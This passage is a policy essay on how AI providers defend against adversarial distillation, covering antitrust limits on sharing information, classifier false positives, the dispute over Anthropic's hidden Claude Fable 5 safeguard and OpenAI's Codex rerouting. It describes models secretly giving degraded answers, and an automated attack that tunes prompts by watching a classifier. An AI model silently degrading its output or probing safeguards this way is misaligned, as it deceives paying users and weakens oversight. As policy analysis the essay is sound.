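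Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were already exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect adversarial distillation. But Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony by the forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it.

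Antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing on prices or limiting supply, and a joint decision to refuse certain customers can look like such an agreement. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that sharing information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2026), the statement made an exception for information that reveals important business details or affects prices. Evidence of distillation may include large amounts of customer data, so companies remain cautious. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 and have since asked for public comments on possible new guidance.

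A bill introduced in July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would go further by protecting companies that share information or help one another against specified AI security risks, including distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security. To use this protection, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those risks. An essay in Just Security argues that legislation is necessary because guidance from federal agencies would not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. Its writers helped develop an earlier version of the proposal, so they are not neutral, but their point about private lawsuits is sound.

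The bill would also protect agreements to delay a release if the companies notified the Justice Department first. Without such an agreement, a company that limits a new model to trusted customers gains little if a rival sells a comparable one to everybody, because distillers would copy the rival's model instead. These agreements also come closest to what antitrust law is meant to prevent, since customers would wait longer for better models and have fewer to choose from.

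Even with legal protection, some sources of answers would stay outside the arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Just Security notes that neither SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, nor any start-up is a member. Resellers and routing services, where SenseTime's vendors got their transcripts, have even less reason to take part, because distillers and data vendors may be among their best customers.

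CNAS suggests that providers share account details, the networks that requests come from, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts, which are scrambled versions that let companies find matching prompts without revealing the text. Each provider can compare these with its own records and judge how strong the case is. If companies shared only a list of banned customers, three providers might all act on one company's mistake, and their agreement would add no evidence. An honest customer on the list might lose access to every leading model at once, while a distiller would still have other ways to get answers.

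## Wrongly flagged customers and the dispute over secret degradation

An honest customer flagged by mistake loses something whether the provider blocks, degrades or misleads. How much they lose depends largely on whether they know what the provider is doing, because a customer who knows can reword a request, appeal or change supplier.

| Response | What an honest customer loses | When the loss stops |
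|---|---|---|
| Refusal | One answer, and sometimes the charge for the request | When the customer rewords the request or uses another model |
| Visible switch to a weaker model | The difference in quality between the two models | When the customer reports the mistake or goes elsewhere |
| Rate limit or puzzles | Time | When the limit expires or the customer passes a check |
| Ban | All access, including for products already in use | When an appeal succeeds or another supplier takes over |
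| Silent degradation | The accuracy of an unknown number of answers, and of any work based on them | When somebody happens to find an error |

A customer who is told of an accusation may still find it hard to answer. *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a post of 24 November 2026 on the forum Hacker News. The writer said that Anthropic had accused their company of distilling Claude and had given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. According to the post, the company trained no models, and the likely cause was automated tests it ran whenever it changed its AI settings. Such tests send many similar requests and store the answers, as a distiller does, but Anthropic's terms do not forbid them. Nobody has confirmed the story. The writer is anonymous and did not publish Anthropic's message, and Anthropic had not commented two days after the post.

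Several forum users suspected that somebody had stolen the company's API key. Anthropic's commercial terms make customers responsible for all activity on their accounts, so a company could lose access over requests it never sent. Cornelißen advises customers to use separate keys for live products and for tests, and to keep logs of what each process sends and why. Such logs might let a company answer an accusation within a day, which it probably could not do if it started collecting evidence only after being accused.

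### An error that spreads unseen

Suppose a hospital research team has a language model read 10,000 patient notes and record who takes a certain drug. The requests are nearly identical and sent automatically, so the provider's monitor wrongly flags them as distillation, and the provider secretly lowers the accuracy of the answers from 98% to 80%. The team checked 50 answers by hand in a trial before the flag and found one mistake, so it sees no reason to check again.

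In fact, 1,000 of the patients take the drug, and 6% of them suffer serious bleeding, three times the 2% rate among the other 9,000. With a fifth of the labels wrong, the group recorded as taking the drug consists of 800 patients who do and 1,800 who don't. Its bleeding rate is 3.2%, against 2.1% for everyone else, so the risk appears to be only about one and a half times as high, instead of the 2.7 times the team would have found at the normal accuracy.

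If the team publishes its result, other researchers may rely on it, and doctors may prescribe the drug to patients who should not have it. Most of the people affected will never have used the provider's service. A ban would have delayed the study while the team found another supplier, but it would not have caused the false result.

### What providers have disclosed about the burden

日本時事新聞 describes the false positive rate of Anthropic's distillation classifier, below 0.1%, as the share of legitimate requests that it blocks by mistake. This matches the usual meaning of the term, but it is not a definition from Anthropic, and 许 gives the figure without saying what it is a share of. On the newspaper's reading, 10 million legitimate requests could result in up to 10,000 mistaken blocks. If the figure were instead the share of blocks that are mistaken, 10,000 blocks would include at most ten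 mistakes.

A low overall rate can also hide a high rate for a few customers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay on a different safeguard, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations send an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect roughly 30% of their requests.

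In June 2026, Anthropic did not charge customers for requests that a classifier blocked before any output, as Bricken, Murag and Grace explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (2026). 许 reports that on 24 September, Anthropic resumed charging for blocks by safeguards with a false positive rate below 0.1%. Anthropic may change the list of charged categories again as it measures those rates.

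The charge for wrongly blocked requests is small for most honest customers. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens at its release, so a blocked request containing 100,000 tokens of earlier conversation would cost $1, before any discount for repeated text. A customer who lost one such request in 1,000 would hardly notice. But Bricken and colleagues warn that resending a refused request leads to another refusal, because the text that triggered the classifier is still in the conversation. A program that automatically sent the same $1 request 20 times would spend $20 and get no answer.

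Developers have also had to change software that no classifier had flagged, because of Anthropic's rule against editing earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic says the most common case is probably programs that shorten old messages. It offers replacements for developers' own methods of doing this, but they are still in beta. People who use Claude only through Anthropic's own apps don't need to do anything.

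OpenAI's customers face similar changes, but its November 2026 account of its defences gives no false positive rate. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the large drop in successful attacks came with more mistaken refusals.

### Two disputes over hidden responses

In February 2026, some customers of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, complained that the company was secretly switching them to an older model. The safeguard behind the switching was meant to prevent cyberattacks, not extraction. One subscriber noticed on 12 February that Codex had become slower and felt different. Its logs showed that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. The subscriber reported in *Ask HN* (2026) that the switch later happened again even though they had verified their identity.

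In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a customer quoted the company's plan to notify people when it rerouted them. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a guide for Codex users, reports that these notices had arrived by April. By then, OpenAI could reroute every request from an account after repeated flags. The guide cites reports of mistaken flags, including one for routine user-interface work. These complaints show that mistakes happened but not how often. OpenAI's guidance for API customers, *Cybersecurity checks*, acknowledges that the company may occasionally flag legitimate security work and limit access during a review.

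The Codex subscriber could prove the switch because the logs showed which model answered. If a provider weakens the chosen model instead, the logs still show the right name. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with building frontier language models in this way, by altering the customer's prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations or using a slightly retrained version. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, as Goldman reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026), but customers would not learn when it affected them. From the start, Anthropic did notify customers when it sent requests that looked like distillation to Opus 4.8.

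Anthropic apologised and gave up the secrecy after a day of criticism. The arguments about hiding the safeguard also apply to defences against extraction, though it was not aimed at extraction itself.

### The case for secrecy

Distillation can harm people who have never used the provider's service. Anthropic argues that copied models are nearly as capable as the best ones but lack comparably strong safeguards, and could therefore do serious damage in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If so, a provider that considers only its own customers leaves out many of the people a successful defence would protect.

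Secrecy also makes it harder for attackers to learn when they have been flagged. The essay on Fable's safeguards, though critical of Anthropic's policy, cites an automated attack published by the UK AI Security Institute that improves its prompts according to whether a classifier flags them. A slightly worse answer gives such an attack much less information than a visible block would. The subtle changes that the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend can work only while distillers don't notice them.

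Anthropic had another reason for secrecy, which Willison quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). A visible safeguard has to be robust because attackers can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and make very few mistakes. Anthropic told Goldman that customers might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. Secrecy may therefore prevent some honest customers from being flagged.

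However, a customer wrongly flagged by the hidden safeguard may lose far more. In the earlier invented example, silent degradation cost an honest customer $2,700, while a rate limit cost $20. If a visible switch to another model also costs $20, a hidden safeguard would do less harm overall only if it flagged fewer than 1/135 as many honest customers.

### The case against secrecy

The simplest objection is that the provider deceives customers who are paying for its best work. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, called a model that becomes less intelligent without the user's knowledge "categorically misaligned AI". He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters, even frustrating ones. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the hidden safeguard "shockingly hostile" in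 a post quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. Customers also worried that they had paid for answers Anthropic had deliberately weakened.

Some critics raised objections that would still apply if Anthropic had notified users or openly refused their requests. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, argued that concentrating these abilities slows scientific progress.

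Secrecy also removes a way to correct mistakes. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that customers' complaints about visible blocks have helped Anthropic make its classifiers more precise. Customers can't report a safeguard they don't know about, and outsiders may not notice if the provider gradually applies it to more kinds of work. One reader of the essay commented that a visible safeguard had switched them to Opus 4.8 while they were checking the mathematics in a research paper. Opus 4.8 did the work so well that they would not have noticed the switch if they hadn't been told. The switch did little harm in that case, but the example suggests that even an attentive customer can miss a drop in quality.

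Evaluators are especially likely to be wrongly flagged because running a benchmark, much like a distillation campaign, involves sending a long series of similar automated requests and storing the answers. If a monitor flagged a safety evaluator, the test would measure the degraded model, and the evaluator might conclude that the model could not help with a dangerous task while other customers were getting its full abilities. Safety researchers who train or examine language models could also trigger a safeguard against building them. Secrecy can also harm customers whom the monitor never flags. The essay's author found that colleagues could not tell whether their work would trigger Anthropic's limits and hesitated to use Fable at all.

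How much reason a customer has to lose trust depends on how often the provider degrades the answers it receives. Suppose a model's normal answers are bad 5% of the time and its degraded answers are bad 50% of the time. If the provider degrades 0.03% of a customer's answers, only about 0.3% of the bad ones are deliberate. If it degrades 30% of them, about 81% of the bad ones are deliberate. Customers don't know which of these rates applies to them.

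Secret degradation may also mislead ordinary customers more than the attackers it targets. Another reader of the essay argued that Chinese laboratories would spend a few hours studying the pattern and then treat a degraded answer as a refusal, which ordinary customers could not do. Someone replied that an attacker who had never seen the full model do AI research might struggle to recognise a degraded answer. The first argument is stronger for distillation. Large distillers use many accounts and already grade the data they collect, so they can compare answers more easily than an honest company with one account.

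### Notice, exemptions and appeals

A provider could state in its terms of service that it sometimes degrades answers, without saying when. Customers could then avoid using the service where a hidden error would be dangerous. Distillers would learn little from this notice, since three US agencies have already recommended the practice in public. But Anthropic's system card gave a general notice of this kind, and it did not prevent the backlash. The notice was also easy to miss, because the launch announcement listed the three visible safeguards and left out the hidden one. Even a clearer notice would not help the hospital team identify which of its 10,000 labels were wrong.

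The provider could withhold information without stating anything false, for example by giving a correct program with a shorter explanation. An honest customer can often see that such an answer is incomplete and ask for more. But an omission can still mislead, for example when an answer about a drug leaves out a dangerous interaction. A rule that allowed only omissions would also exclude most of the methods that do lasting damage to a clone, such as random labels. It may also exclude adjusting a language model's internal calculations, as Anthropic proposed, because a weaker model can make mistakes as well as leave things out.

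Exempting medicine and other high-stakes work would prevent some of the worst errors, but the provider would have to recognise that work reliably. If it relied on the text of the request, a distiller could claim to be a doctor. The provider could verify customers instead. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes a programme through which security professionals can apply for access when classifiers interrupt their work. Hospitals and independent evaluators could have a similar programme. Since distillers would want those accounts too, the exemption should only protect customers from being given false answers, and the provider should still be free to refuse requests or close the account.

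Human review is affordable for accounts, if not for individual requests. Spending half an hour on each of the 1,899 flagged accounts in the base-rate example would take about 950 hours and, at $50 an hour, cost less than $48,000, compared with the $2.4 million loss from silently degrading them all. But a reviewer who sees only the traffic may be unable to tell regression tests from distillation. The customer has the most useful evidence, such as the code that sends the requests, and asking for it reveals that the account was flagged.

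Customers also can't appeal against a decision they don't know about. A provider that used silent degradation could at least refund customers afterwards and send them a list of the affected answers. Sending the list to every affected customer would show distillers which data to discard. Sending it only to customers whom a reviewer had cleared would reduce that risk, although a distiller who fooled the reviewer would get the list too. Timing also matters, because the hospital team could redo its labels if it heard before publication, but a year later doctors might already have acted on the result.
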